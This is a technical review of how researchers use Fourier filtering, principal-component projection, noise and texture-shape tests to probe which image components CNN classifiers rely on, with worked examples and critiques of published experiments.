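# Frequency and Principal-Component Probes of What Image Classifiers Rely On

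## How an image is split into coarse and fine components

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label such as "frog" or "truck". Its developers train it on labelled pictures and then count its mistakes on pictures not used in training. That count reveals little about which parts of a picture the classifier relies on, so experimenters use frequency and principal-component probes to find out. They split each picture into coarse components (broad patches of light and colour) and fine ones (edges, texture, noise), then remove, distort, amplify or isolate some of them and record how the classifier's answers change.

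Much of the interest in separating coarse and fine components comes from overfitting. Networks typically score higher on their training images than on new ones, and fine detail is an obvious possible cause. Hacohen and Weinshall (2022), in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, mention the common assumption that the least variable components of natural images represent noise. A network that memorised this noise would score higher on the training images but not on new ones. It is hard to determine whether networks do this, partly because quite different experiments have similar names.

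### Splitting a picture into waves

A greyscale picture is a grid of $H \times W$ brightness values. The two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform rewrites the grid as a sum of waves, each one a set of parallel light and dark stripes running across the whole picture. Two whole numbers identify a wave: $u$, the number of light-dark cycles it completes from left to right, and $v$, the number from top to bottom. Together they fix the direction of the stripes and their spacing. The transform computes one coefficient per wave:

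$$\hat{x}(u,v)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{HW}}\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\sum_{w=0}^{W-1}x(h,w)\,e^{-2\pi i\left(uw/W+vh/H\right)}$$

The coefficient is a complex number. Its size gives the wave's strength (amplitude), and its angle gives the position of the crests (phase). The coefficient at $(0,0)$ holds the average brightness. An inverse transform rebuilds the picture exactly. A colour picture takes three transforms, one each for the red, green and blue grids. *Do Generalized-Gamma Scale Mixtures of Normals Fit Large Image Datasets?* (2025) points out that each coefficient depends on and affects the entire image. This means that one cannot use the transform to blur a single corner.

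The spatial frequency of a wave is its distance from zero, $\sqrt{u^2+v^2}$. A low-pass filter keeps the coarse components of an image by setting every coefficient outside a chosen radius $r$ to zero and then inverting the transform. A high-pass filter keeps the coefficients outside the radius instead, and a band-pass filter keeps those in a ring between two radii. Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, applied low-pass filters to two standard collections of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures, CIFAR-10 (ten classes of animals and vehicles) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They chose a radius of 11 for CIFAR-10 and 4.25 for SVHN so that people could still recognise the objects. By a count of grid points, the CIFAR-10 mask keeps 377 of the 1,024 coefficients in each colour channel, and the SVHN mask keeps 61.

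A simple example is a row of eight pixels, with the left half dark (0) and the right half bright (8). We keep only the average and the wave that completes one cycle across the row.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Coarse part | 2.00 | −0.83 | −0.83 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 8.83 | 8.83 | 6.00 |
| Fine part | −2.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 | −2.00 | 2.00 | −0.83 | −0.83 | 2.00 |

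The two parts add up to the original. The coarse part, which holds 85% of the row's variance, already shows that the right side is brighter, but the jump between pixels 4 and 5 has shrunk from 8 to 4. The fine part, here a single wave of three cycles, supplies the rest of the jump. (The coarse row also rises at its far left because the transform treats the row as if it repeated forever, so that pixel 8 sits next to pixel 1 and makes a second edge.)

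The coarse part also falls below 0 and rises above 8, although the original contains no such values. This effect is called ringing. A sharp frequency cutoff is equivalent to replacing each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, with weights that alternate between positive and negative with distance from the centre. Near an edge, the negative weights push the result past the true value. In a continuous signal, raising the cutoff moves the ripples closer to the edge, but the overshoot remains about 9% of the jump.

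A sharp mask leaves faint ghost lines beside the edges in the filtered picture, and the classifier may be reacting to those. Jo and Bengio kept the sharp mask and accepted some visible artefacts. *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* (Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues, 2024) used a Butterworth filter of order 5, which fades waves out gradually. A wave of frequency $f$ keeps the fraction $1/\sqrt{1+(f/f_c)^{10}}$ of its amplitude, where $f_c$ is the cutoff. That is 71% at the cutoff and 13% at one and a half times the cutoff. The drawback is that neighbouring bands overlap a little.

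### Splitting a picture by principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) starts from the dataset and looks for the patterns along which its pictures differ most. First, flatten each picture into one long column of numbers; a CIFAR-10 picture becomes a column of $32\times32\times3=3{,}072$. Subtract the average picture $\mu$. Then compute the covariance matrix

$$\Sigma=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^\top$$

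whose entry in row $a$ and column $b$ records how strongly pixels $a$ and $b$ rise and fall together across the $n$ pictures. An eigenvector of this matrix is a pattern that the matrix merely stretches, $\Sigma u=\lambda u$, and the stretching factor $\lambda$, its eigenvalue, equals the variance of the dataset along that pattern. Sorted from the largest eigenvalue down, these patterns are the principal components. The explained variance of the first $k$ is their share of the total, $(\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_k)/(\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_{3072})$.

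The equivalent of a low-pass filter is projection onto the first $k$ components:

$$x_k=\mu+U_kU_k^\top(x-\mu)$$

The columns of $U_k$ are the first $k$ eigenvectors. The product $U_k^\top(x-\mu)$ reduces the image to $k$ numbers, and multiplying by $U_k$ converts them back into an image of the original size. Because this image still has 3,072 values, an existing, unmodified classifier can take it as input. The fine component is $x - x_k$.

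For example, consider a toy dataset of four-pixel rows, with the ends joined as before. Suppose each pixel has variance 4, neighbours have covariance 2, and pixels two steps apart have covariance 1. The first principal component is then $(1,1,1,1)$, overall brightness, with eigenvalue 9. The next two are $(1,0,-1,0)$ and $(0,1,0,-1)$, shifted copies of a one-cycle wave, with eigenvalue 3 each. The last is $(1,-1,1,-1)$, the finest stripe that four pixels allow, with eigenvalue 1. (A computer would rescale these patterns to length one, which doesn't change the eigenvalues.) The eigenvalues sum to 16, so brightness alone explains 56% of the variance and the finest stripe 6%. The principal components here are the Fourier waves, ordered from coarse to fine, although nothing in PCA specifies waves.

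### Why the two orderings nearly agree

That was no accident of the numbers. In photographs, how much two pixels have in common depends mostly on how far apart they are, and hardly at all on where in the frame they sit. Write their covariance as $c(x-x')$, a function of the separation alone, and apply it to a sine wave of frequency $\omega$:

$$\sum_x c(x-x')\sin(\omega x+\alpha)=\Big(\sum_z c(z)\cos\omega z\Big)\sin(\omega x'+\alpha)$$

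This follows from substituting $z=x-x'$ and expanding the sine of the sum. The terms in $\sin\omega z$ cancel in pairs because $c(z)=c(-z)$, leaving the same wave multiplied by a number. The wave is therefore an eigenvector, and the number in the large parentheses is its eigenvalue, the average power of that wave across the dataset.

Strictly, the argument requires an image without borders. In *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, Torralba and Weiss (2026) show that the result becomes exact only as the image size goes to infinity, then test how well it holds at 32 pixels. Across the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the strengths of 32 randomly chosen waves varied almost independently of one another, as the theory predicts.

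The coarse wave-like principal components come first because of a second regularity in natural images, the falling spectrum. The average amplitude of a wave drops roughly in proportion to $1/f$, where $f$ is its spatial frequency. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) gives the example of an image with large tree trunks and little leaf detail, which has its power at low frequencies. The same paper describes it as striking that such different collections of natural images all show this scaling.

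*A toolbox for calculating objective image properties in aesthetics research* (2024) reports that amplitude falls with frequency as $1/f^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ on average between 0.8 and 1.5 and most often near 1.2. Power is amplitude squared, so its exponent is twice as large, about 2.4. At $\alpha=1.2$, a wave of 16 cycles has about one twenty-eighth of the amplitude of a one-cycle wave; across the reported range, the ratio runs from about a ninth to a sixty-fourth. Throughout this range the eigenvalues shrink as frequency grows, so sorting components by variance gives nearly the same order as sorting them by frequency. Ramesh and colleagues confirmed this by projecting pictures onto one principal component at a time and finding that the dominant frequency of the result was higher for components further down the variance ranking.

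The most basic difference between the two orderings is that PCA depends on the dataset and the Fourier transform does not. If the neighbour covariance in the toy example changes from 2 to −2, as might happen in a collection of narrow stripes, the eigenvalues of brightness and the finest stripe swap, so the stripe comes first with 9 and brightness last with 1. In satellite photographs of ploughed fields, which have long regular rows, one fine wave may also carry a lot of the variance. PCA on flattened colour pictures also mixes the three colour channels, so a component can be a contrast between colours, which spatial frequency does not describe. Finally, waves with the same frequency but different directions have the same radius but may have different variances.

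Principal components must also be estimated from a finite sample, and the estimates are least reliable for the weakest components. Ramesh and colleagues drew repeated samples of 5,000 to 20,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and found that blocks of components spanned similar spaces each time, more reliably at the top of the ranking than at the bottom. PCA is also hard to apply to large pictures. For 256 by 256 colour photographs from ImageNet, the standard large benchmark with 1,000 classes, the covariance matrix would have nearly 39 billion entries. So experiments on ImageNet mostly use Fourier filters, and PCA experiments mostly use small pictures.

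A frequency ring of fixed width contains more waves the further it lies from zero frequency, whereas a block of principal components can be set to a fixed number, such as 100. Researchers disagree over whether a fair comparison should equalise the number of components or their explained variance.

### Four interventions

Once the picture is in pieces, an experimenter can do four things with them.

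The simplest probe removes components only at test time. Researchers train the classifier on ordinary pictures, then measure how far its accuracy falls on filtered ones. Hacohen and Weinshall did this with PCA, testing networks at successive points in training on pictures reduced to their first 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 components. This tests whether a particular classifier can do without the removed components. However, accuracy may fall either because the classifier lost information it was using or because the filtered pictures are unlike any it was trained on, for example because they contain ghost lines.

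Adding noise leaves every component in place and disturbs one band, or even one wave. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, credit Yin and colleagues with the procedure for measuring how sensitive trained models are to such disturbances. This sensitivity doesn't show whether a band holds anything useful, because noise can cause errors even in a band that doesn't help the classifier. The falling spectrum also complicates the measurement, because noise of a fixed strength that barely changes a one-cycle wave will swamp a 16-cycle wave, which was perhaps 28 times weaker to begin with.

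A third option is to train a new classifier on only one component, filtering the training and test images in the same way so that the test images resemble those the classifier was trained on. The accuracy shows how much information about the label the component contains, at least in a form that the chosen network can learn. It provides no information about classifiers trained on whole images.

Amplification does the opposite and strengthens a component. Hacohen and Weinshall amplified the signal tenfold in either the top or the bottom 1.5% of CIFAR-10's principal components (about 46 of 3,072), trained networks on the altered images, and tested them on the originals. This shows how a component affects training once it is large enough to be easy to learn. Whitening also rescales components, but it gives them all equal variance, which removes the distinction between strong and weak directions.

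### Reliance, availability and the two gaps

Reliance and availability are easy to confuse. Removing a component measures reliance, which is how much a trained classifier's answers depend on that component. Training a new classifier on the component alone measures availability, which is how much information the component contains about the label.

Ramesh and colleagues give the clearest demonstration that fine components can contain information that a network trained on ordinary pictures cannot use. They trained a ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, on ImageNet pictures filtered to keep only frequencies between 30 and 45. People cannot recognise the objects in such pictures, yet the network reached 65% accuracy on test pictures filtered the same way. When they instead trained a network on ordinary pictures and removed all frequencies below 30 at test time, its accuracy fell to 0.1%,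 which is chance level for 1,000 classes.

They conclude that trained networks largely ignore fine components. The 0.1% figure alone supports only the narrower claim that fine components are not enough for a normally trained network to classify images. The network might still use them to refine a classification based on coarse components. Testing this requires the reverse experiment, which removes the fine components and keeps the coarse ones.

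The train-test gap is training accuracy minus accuracy on unseen pictures from the same source, and it is the usual measure of overfitting. The distribution-shift gap is accuracy on ordinary test pictures minus accuracy on test pictures that are filtered, corrupted or from another source. Suppose a network scores 100% on its training pictures, 95% on ordinary test pictures and 80% on low-pass versions of those test pictures. Its train-test gap is 5 points and its distribution-shift gap is 15. Jo and Bengio's "generalization gap" is the largest difference in accuracy among several filtered and unfiltered test sets, which makes it a distribution-shift gap in the terms used here.

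A classifier's drop in accuracy on filtered test pictures does not measure its train-test gap. Jo and Bengio argue that superficial cues found in both the training and the test pictures help a network on both. A classifier could therefore rely heavily on fine texture, lose most of its accuracy when that texture is filtered out, and still have almost no train-test gap. Fine components cause overfitting only if the network learns fine patterns that go with the labels in the training set but not in new pictures. Filtering test pictures cannot by itself show whether this has happened.

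### Two meanings of frequency

The word "frequency" can also cause confusion because it has two meanings. Everything above concerns image frequency, the number of cycles a pattern completes across a picture. Theorists of neural networks often mean the frequency of the learned function, which describes how the classifier's output varies as a picture changes gradually along some direction. The function has low frequency in that direction if the output moves slowly from one value to another, and high frequency if it swings back and forth many times.

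Image frequency and the frequency of the function that responds to it are independent in principle. A detector whose score rises steadily with the strength of a fine checkerboard responds to a high image frequency through a low-frequency function. A classifier that switched between "cat" and "dog" ten times as a picture grew brighter would respond to a low image frequency through a high-frequency function, since overall brightness is the coarsest component of an image.

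Spectral bias means that networks tend to fit smooth, slowly varying input-output functions first and add faster variation later. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues named it in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018). Their basic experiment used no images. They trained a six-layer network to reproduce a curve on the interval from 0 to 1, built from ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50 in steps of 5. The network learned the slower waves first, even when the faster ones had up to ten times the amplitude. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) derived a rate for simple network models. The time to learn a wave of frequency $k$ grows as $k^2$, so a wave with ten times the frequency takes about a hundred times as long. Hacohen and Weinshall describe a separate tendency, PC-bias, to learn the high-variance principal components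 of the input first.

Nothing in spectral bias says that networks learn the coarse parts of pictures before the fine parts. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues tested for a connection on CIFAR-10. They mixed into the training labels an artificial error of the form

$$S(X)=\alpha\left(1+\sin(2\pi f\,\langle X,F_k\rangle)\right)$$

where $F_k$ is a picture of a pure wave with image frequency $k$, and $\langle X,F_k\rangle$ measures how much of that wave the picture $X$ contains. The formula holds both frequencies side by side: $k$ sets how fine the pattern in the picture is, and $f$ sets how fast the label error oscillates as that pattern gets stronger. With $f$ held fixed, the networks picked up the error most readily when $k$ was low but not zero. So in practice the two kinds of frequency do interact. The explanation could lie in the weakness of fine components in natural pictures, in the denser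 coverage that training data give to coarse directions, or in the convolutional design of the networks, and the experiment could not tell these apart.

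## Filtering the images shown to a trained classifier

Researchers who filter pictures only at test time can do so at a series of cutoffs and plot accuracy against the cutoff.

On 32-by-32-pixel pictures, a low-pass series starts at a radius of 0, where only the average colour of each picture remains and accuracy is near chance (10% for ten classes). It ends at a radius of about 23, the corner of the frequency grid, where the filter removes nothing and accuracy is normal. The design fixes both endpoints, so the series measures how quickly accuracy rises between them. If accuracy is already normal at a radius of 8, the classifier can classify the pictures without any waves of more than 8 cycles. A high-pass series starts with the full picture and removes progressively higher frequencies until only the finest detail remains.

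Both curves are worth plotting because one cannot be inferred from the other. Suppose that at some cutoff a classifier scores 90% on the coarse parts of the images and 80% on the fine parts. Either part is then nearly enough by itself, so removing the fine part lowers accuracy only slightly, even if the classifier normally uses it. If the scores are 30% and 15%, the classifier needs both parts together. A small loss of accuracy under low-pass filtering therefore shows that the classifier can work without fine components, but not that it doesn't normally use them.

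### Jo and Bengio's cross-tests

Jo and Bengio used only one low-pass cutoff for each dataset, but they also trained networks on filtered pictures. They made three versions each of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, trained networks on every version, and tested each network on all three versions of its dataset. The versions were the ordinary pictures, the low-pass pictures described earlier, and pictures filtered with a random mask, which sets each Fourier coefficient to zero with a probability of 10%. They drew the random mask once, separately for each colour channel, and applied it to every picture. Because the channels were masked differently, some masks visibly distorted the colours. The random mask removes some coefficients across the whole spectrum, whereas the low-pass mask removes all frequencies above the cutoff.

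The classifiers were convolutional neural networks (CNNs) with either 92 or 200 layers. A CNN slides small learned filters across a picture. The 200-layer networks misclassified the following percentages of CIFAR-10 test pictures.

| Training pictures | Ordinary test | Low-pass test | Randomly masked test | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.22 | 23.37 | 11.26 | 18.15 |
| Low-pass | 6.35 | 7.07 | 17.09 | 10.74 |
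| Randomly masked | 6.47 | 34.19 | 5.90 | 28.29 |
| All three together | 5.37 | 7.25 | 6.30 | 1.88 |

The largest gap, 28 percentage points, was for the network trained on randomly masked images and tested on low-pass-filtered ones. The ordinarily trained network lost 18 points on low-pass-filtered images. These gaps reflect distribution shift, not the difference between training and test accuracy.

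The information that the filter destroyed accounts for roughly 2 points of the 18-point loss, and the other 16 depend on what the ordinary network had learned. This estimate comes from a network trained on low-pass images, which had a 7.07% error rate on low-pass tests, about 2 points higher than the ordinary network's error rate on ordinary tests. Jo and Bengio conclude that CNNs rely on superficial statistics of the training images and do not learn the abstract concepts behind the labels.

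The 2-point difference is also hard to reconcile with simple overfitting. The network trained with fine components made fewer mistakes on new ordinary pictures than the low-pass network made on new low-pass ones. If it had merely memorised noise in the fine components, we would expect it to make more mistakes. This evidence is weak, though, because Jo and Bengio trained each network from a single random seed.

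The pattern on SVHN was similar, but the effect was smaller. The ordinary 200-layer network's error rose from 1.88% to 8.31% on low-pass images, even though the SVHN mask keeps far fewer coefficients than the CIFAR-10 mask. Blurred digits are presumably easier to recognize than blurred frogs and trucks. Because the mask radii differ, these results do not compare the two datasets at a common cutoff.

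Depth made little difference to the gap. Going from 92 to 200 layers narrowed the ordinary network's gap from 20.21 to 18.15 points on CIFAR-10 and from 6.46 to 6.43 on SVHN. Each network was run with one seed, so even the 2-point change on CIFAR-10 could be due to chance.

### Removing one band at a time

A low-pass filter removes every frequency above its cutoff, so a drop in accuracy can't be traced to particular frequencies among those removed. In *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Abello, Hirata and Wang (2021) removed one ring of frequencies at a time and kept the rest. They sized the rings to hold equal shares of what they call energy, averaged over the test pictures. They used five rings of 20% for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and ten rings of 10% for two sets of larger pictures (160 by 160 pixels), a version of ImageNet with nine broad animal classes and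 the face collection VGGFace2. They never removed the average brightness, because doing so severely distorts a picture.

The third and fourth of the five rings mattered most on CIFAR-10, the second and third on SVHN, and the lower rings on the ImageNet animals. Results for the faces were broadly similar to those for the animals, with the second ring slightly ahead in some networks. The curves for three families of CNN (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) differed in height but had much the same shape. Depth had minimal effect here too.

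Part of the disagreement between small and large pictures may arise because whether a wave counts as fine or coarse depends on the picture's size. In a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 picture, the finest horizontal wave completes 16 cycles. In a 160-pixel picture the limit is 80 cycles, so a wave of 16 cycles is fairly coarse. If recognising an animal takes about a dozen cycles across the frame, the same waves will count as fine in one dataset and coarse in the other. Abello and colleagues report that image size plays a significant role, but they did not run the same pictures at several sizes, which would test this explanation directly.

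Abello and colleagues also divided each loss of accuracy by the mean squared difference between the filtered and original pictures. Middle and higher frequencies scored highest by this measure on every dataset, partly because of how the researchers drew the rings. They define energy as the size of a coefficient, whereas squared error depends on its square. One wave of strength 10 and ten waves of strength 1 have the same total size, but removing the single wave produces a squared error of 100 and removing the ten produces 10. Fine rings contain many weak waves, so they have small squared errors, and the ratio rises even where the loss of accuracy is the same. The ratio is still informative for someone who wants to fool a classifier with small changes, as the researchers intended, but it is poor evidence that the classifier relies more on fine detail.

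Abello and colleagues themselves suggest that "mid-frequency" describes the bias better than "high-frequency". *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification* (2022) uses "frequency bias" for what seems to be the reverse, that CNNs prefer low and middle frequencies over high ones. Both claims can be true, because a network may get most of its accuracy from coarse components, as the 2022 paper claims, and still lose more accuracy when a faint middle band is removed than the band's small contribution to the image would suggest.

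### Pictures classified by their fine part

Low-pass results show only that a network makes errors when fine components are removed. More direct evidence that it relies on those components would be a picture it classifies correctly from the fine part alone but incorrectly from the coarse part alone. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) looked for such pictures in the CIFAR-10 test set in *High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on ordinary pictures, split test pictures at a frequency radius of 12, and gave the network each part separately. Counting grid points gives 441 coefficients per colour channel in the coarse part and 583 in the fine part.

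In their examples, the coarse version of an image looks almost identical to the original, yet the network gives it a wrong label. The fine version looks nearly black to a human, but the network labels it correctly. In a post about the work, *High-frequency component helps explain the generalization of convolutional neural networks*, Wang (2020) puts the number of such images at about 600, or 6% if that is a count over the whole test set of 10,000.

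Some of the 600 will be correct by luck, since a random guess among ten classes is right one time in ten. If the network lost 18 points on coarse versions, as Jo and Bengio's 200-layer network did at a radius of 11, that would be about 1,800 pictures, and random guesses on the fine versions would get about 180 of them right. The reported 600 is more than three times that, so the fine parts probably do carry usable information for this network. But the estimate uses a figure from a different network, and guesses may not spread evenly over the classes.

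Wang's explanation is that a finite dataset contains fine patterns that happen to go with the labels. Training rewards any pattern that lowers the error, so a network has no incentive to learn from the coarse components alone. Wang explicitly denies claiming that networks are inclined towards high frequencies. Wang and colleagues also distinguish the use of fine components from overfitting. (Their separate experiment with shuffled labels concerns memorisation, where that distinction matters most.)

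Wang and colleagues checked whether the network might be responding to noise by splitting the pictures another way, with a singular value decomposition. This method rewrites the pixel grid of a single picture as a ranked sum of simple patterns, and dropping the weakest ones is a common way to remove noise. Far fewer pictures then showed the effect, which they take as a sign that the signal is more than random noise. A more cautious reading is that the effect depends on the method used to split the picture.

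The same test gave a milder result on object detection, where a network must locate objects as well as name them. Wang and colleagues ran the RetinaNet detector on 5,000 photographs from the COCO collection. Its average precision, the usual detection score, was 35.6% on the originals, 27.5% on versions with only the coarse components, and 10.7% on versions with only the fine ones. Yet in 1,684 photographs, removing the fine components improved detection of some objects. Ramesh and colleagues' chance-level result on ImageNet, described earlier, was more extreme.

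### Texture, shape and people

Jo and Bengio, and also Wang and colleagues, rely on a comparison with human vision that they did not measure. Jo and Bengio printed sample pictures to show that the objects remain recognisable, and Wang and colleagues assumed that people perceive only the coarse part of an image. Researchers in a related area did give people and networks the same test, but they studied texture and shape instead of frequency.

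In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Robert Geirhos and colleagues argued against the view, which they called the shape hypothesis, that CNNs build up increasingly complex representations of object shapes. They used style transfer, an image-generation technique, to make test pictures in which shape and texture conflicted. When the outline of a boat was filled with the texture of a chair, for example, CNNs tended to answer "chair" and people "boat". The preference was not built into the architecture, since a standard ResNet-50 learned to classify by shape when they trained it on a restyled version of ImageNet. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith similarly found that CNNs trained on conflicting cues learn to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture.

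Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the conflict test. The pasted-in "texture" also carried colour and pieces of outline from its source. It covered the background as well as the object, so it occupied more of the picture than the shape cue did. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which could have nudged them towards shape. A more basic problem is that a forced choice shows which cue a classifier follows when the two disagree, and a classifier might follow a conspicuous cue even if it could easily classify images without it.

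Burgert and colleagues removed cues one at a time. They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with neighbours of similar brightness and colour, smoothing surfaces while keeping most edges. They suppressed shape by cutting the picture into a grid and shuffling the tiles. A 3-by-3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up the parts of an object. They removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people viewed pictures for 200 milliseconds each and chose among 16 written category names, and the networks classified the same 800 pictures. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the unaltered pictures.

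| | Outline broken (3×3) | Parts broken (6×6) | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a newer CNN) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT (a vision transformer) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| Swin (a vision transformer) | 92.4 | 71.3 | 90.6 | 94.1 |
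| CLIP (trained on pictures with captions) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Every network lost the most accuracy when the tiles were small. The basic ResNet-50 kept only 28% of its accuracy on shuffled tiles, which leave texture intact. A network that mainly recognised textures should have done better. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend on local shape, meaning the contours of an object's parts, and that this dependence was misinterpreted as a texture bias in the conflict test.

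The results still support a weaker version of the older claim. Smoothing the texture reduced people's accuracy by 2% and the basic ResNet-50's by about 20%, so the network depended on fine surface detail much more than people did, though it depended even more on local shape. The test probably understates this dependence on surface detail, because Burgert and colleagues took most of the pictures from those that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. In a separate analysis of all 1,000 ImageNet classes, average accuracy fell to 62% of normal under smoothing and 24% under 6-by-6 shuffling. Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes, but the loss from smoothing was nearly twice as large as in the first test.

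The smoothing test is also weak evidence about spatial frequency itself. On sample ImageNet pictures, the bilateral filter left 49% of the high-frequency energy, much of it presumably in the edges. Gaussian blur, a true low-pass filter, left 31% and damaged the edges more. Local contours consist partly of high-frequency components. A network that relied on sharp part-level edges would therefore do badly under Jo and Bengio's low-pass filter and fairly well under Burgert's bilateral filter, so the two studies are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest.

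The comparison across architectures gives little evidence that transformers are naturally more shape-oriented. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the picture into patches and computes relations among all of them, so it has access to the whole outline from the start, yet its profile resembled that of the ResNet-50 with modern training. CLIP came closest to people on every measure except colour, where EfficientNet, another CNN, came closer. Burgert and colleagues suggest that matching pictures to captions encourages attention to meaning over surface cues, but CLIP also learned from different pictures, and the test cannot separate the two effects. All the transformers tested have about 87 million parameters, so the result may not carry over to the far larger vision-language models in use in 2026.

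The features a ResNet-50 relies on also changed with the subject matter. Burgert and colleagues trained it on everyday photographs, medical images, and aerial and satellite pictures. Smoothing had little effect on most of the everyday datasets but caused substantial losses on all five aerial ones, where classes such as farmland and residential areas are distinguished largely by texture. In most of the medical sets, removing colour caused the most notable losses. Results from standard benchmark datasets therefore support only limited conclusions about CNNs in general.

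### Unfamiliar pictures

In all of these experiments, accuracy may fall because the filtered images are unlike those the classifier was trained on. For example, a sharp low-pass mask adds ghost lines beside every edge. If these lines disrupt the outline detectors of a network that relies only on coarse outlines, its accuracy will fall even though it never used fine components. Tile shuffling has the same problem because it adds a grid of false edges.

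Jo and Bengio checked informally that people could still recognise the filtered pictures, and Burgert and colleagues tested this with participants. These checks rule out the possibility that the filter simply destroyed the object, but they do not show that the pictures are ordinary for a network. Training a new network on filtered pictures goes a little further, because it measures how much information the filter removed. On CIFAR-10, that missing information explains only about 2 of the 18 points lost. The remaining 16 could still come from the original network's reliance on what was filtered out, its unfamiliarity with filtered pictures, or both.

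Jo and Bengio's mixed training leaves open why the original network failed on filtered pictures. A network trained on all three versions of CIFAR-10 at once had a largest difference of only 1.88 points between versions, and its error on ordinary pictures barely changed. The gap may have closed because the filtered pictures had become familiar. But mixed training also rewards a network for finding coarse cues that work when the fine ones are missing, so it may have changed what the network relies on. Jo and Bengio themselves doubted that the network had learned anything deeper than a superficial robustness to these particular filters.

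In the other rows of their table, the network trained on low-pass images made fewer errors on ordinary images (6.35%) than on low-pass ones (7.07%), even though it had never seen the finest components. Novelty by itself therefore does not have to hurt accuracy, but some kinds clearly do, since the same network had a 17.09% error rate on randomly masked images. The network trained on randomly masked images had plenty of experience with filtering artefacts but did worst of all on the low-pass set, so exposure to one filter's artefacts gave no protection against another's.

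Another partial answer is to use two different filters for the same cue, since they are unlikely to leave the same artefacts. Burgert and colleagues repeated their comparison of subject areas with Gaussian blur in place of the bilateral filter and rotated tiles in place of shuffled ones. The results agreed closely except on two medical datasets. They also point out that modern training recipes include distortions that resemble tile shuffling, such as blanking out random squares. Some of the apparent progress from the basic to the modern ResNet-50 may therefore come from training on similar distortions.

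Abello and colleagues divide by squared error, which adjusts for how much a picture has changed but not for how odd the change is. A more direct check on the ghost lines would be to compare a sharp mask with a gradual one, such as the Butterworth filter, at the same cutoff. The two remove nearly the same components but leave different artefacts, so similar accuracy under both would make the ghost lines an unlikely cause of the classifier's errors.

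The objection is weakest against Wang's 600 pictures. A nearly black image of edges is very unfamiliar to a classifier, but unfamiliarity can explain a wrong answer much more easily than a right one. Correct answers on filtered pictures, once they clearly exceed chance, are therefore better evidence that a classifier can use the information that remains than wrong answers are that it needs the information removed.

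## Adding noise to one band at a time

Setting a band to zero is the same as adding the negative of the picture's content in that band. The picture therefore fixes the size of the disturbance, which is large for coarse bands and small for fine ones. Noise is gentler because the experimenter chooses its strength. The original signal stays in the picture, and weak noise leaves the picture close to those the classifier saw in training. The experimenter can also raise the strength step by step until the classifier fails, then compare the strength needed in each band.

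The noise can be a single pure wave, which lets the experimenter test each frequency separately, or random noise filtered down to one band, which vision scientists had already used to test people.

### Fourier heat maps

A Fourier heat map shows how often a classifier errs when its pictures carry one added wave. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, disturb each test picture $X$ as follows:

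$$\tilde{X}_{i,j}=X+r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

Here $U_{i,j}$ is a pure wave scaled to length one, $v$ sets its strength, and $r$ is $+1$ or $-1$, chosen at random separately for each colour channel. For each frequency, they measure the error rate over many pictures and show it as the colour of the point $(i,j)$ on a map, with the lowest frequencies at the centre. They use $v=4$ for CIFAR-10 and 15.7 for ImageNet. If $v$ applies to each channel, as the formula suggests, the typical change per pixel is about 12% of the full brightness range on CIFAR-10 and 7% on ImageNet, so the stripes are easy to see.

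Tsuzuku and Sato had drawn similar maps a year earlier in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018), while looking for one pattern that would fool a network on most pictures. Their maps put the highest frequencies at the centre and show the share of predictions that changed, right or wrong, whereas those of Yin and colleagues show errors. On CIFAR-10, they limited the change at any pixel to 10/255 of the brightness range. The most damaging wave changed 51% to 82% of the predictions of four CNNs, while random noise under the same limit changed 5% to 8%. On ImageNet, a single wave chosen for all four networks together changed 35% to 50%.

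Waves are effective because a convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position. By the algebra that made waves the eigenvectors of a shift-invariant covariance, such a layer returns each wave as the same wave multiplied by a gain $g(u,v)$. A disturbance with Fourier coefficients $\hat\delta(u,v)$ therefore produces an output of energy

$$\sum_{u,v}|g(u,v)|^2\,|\hat\delta(u,v)|^2$$

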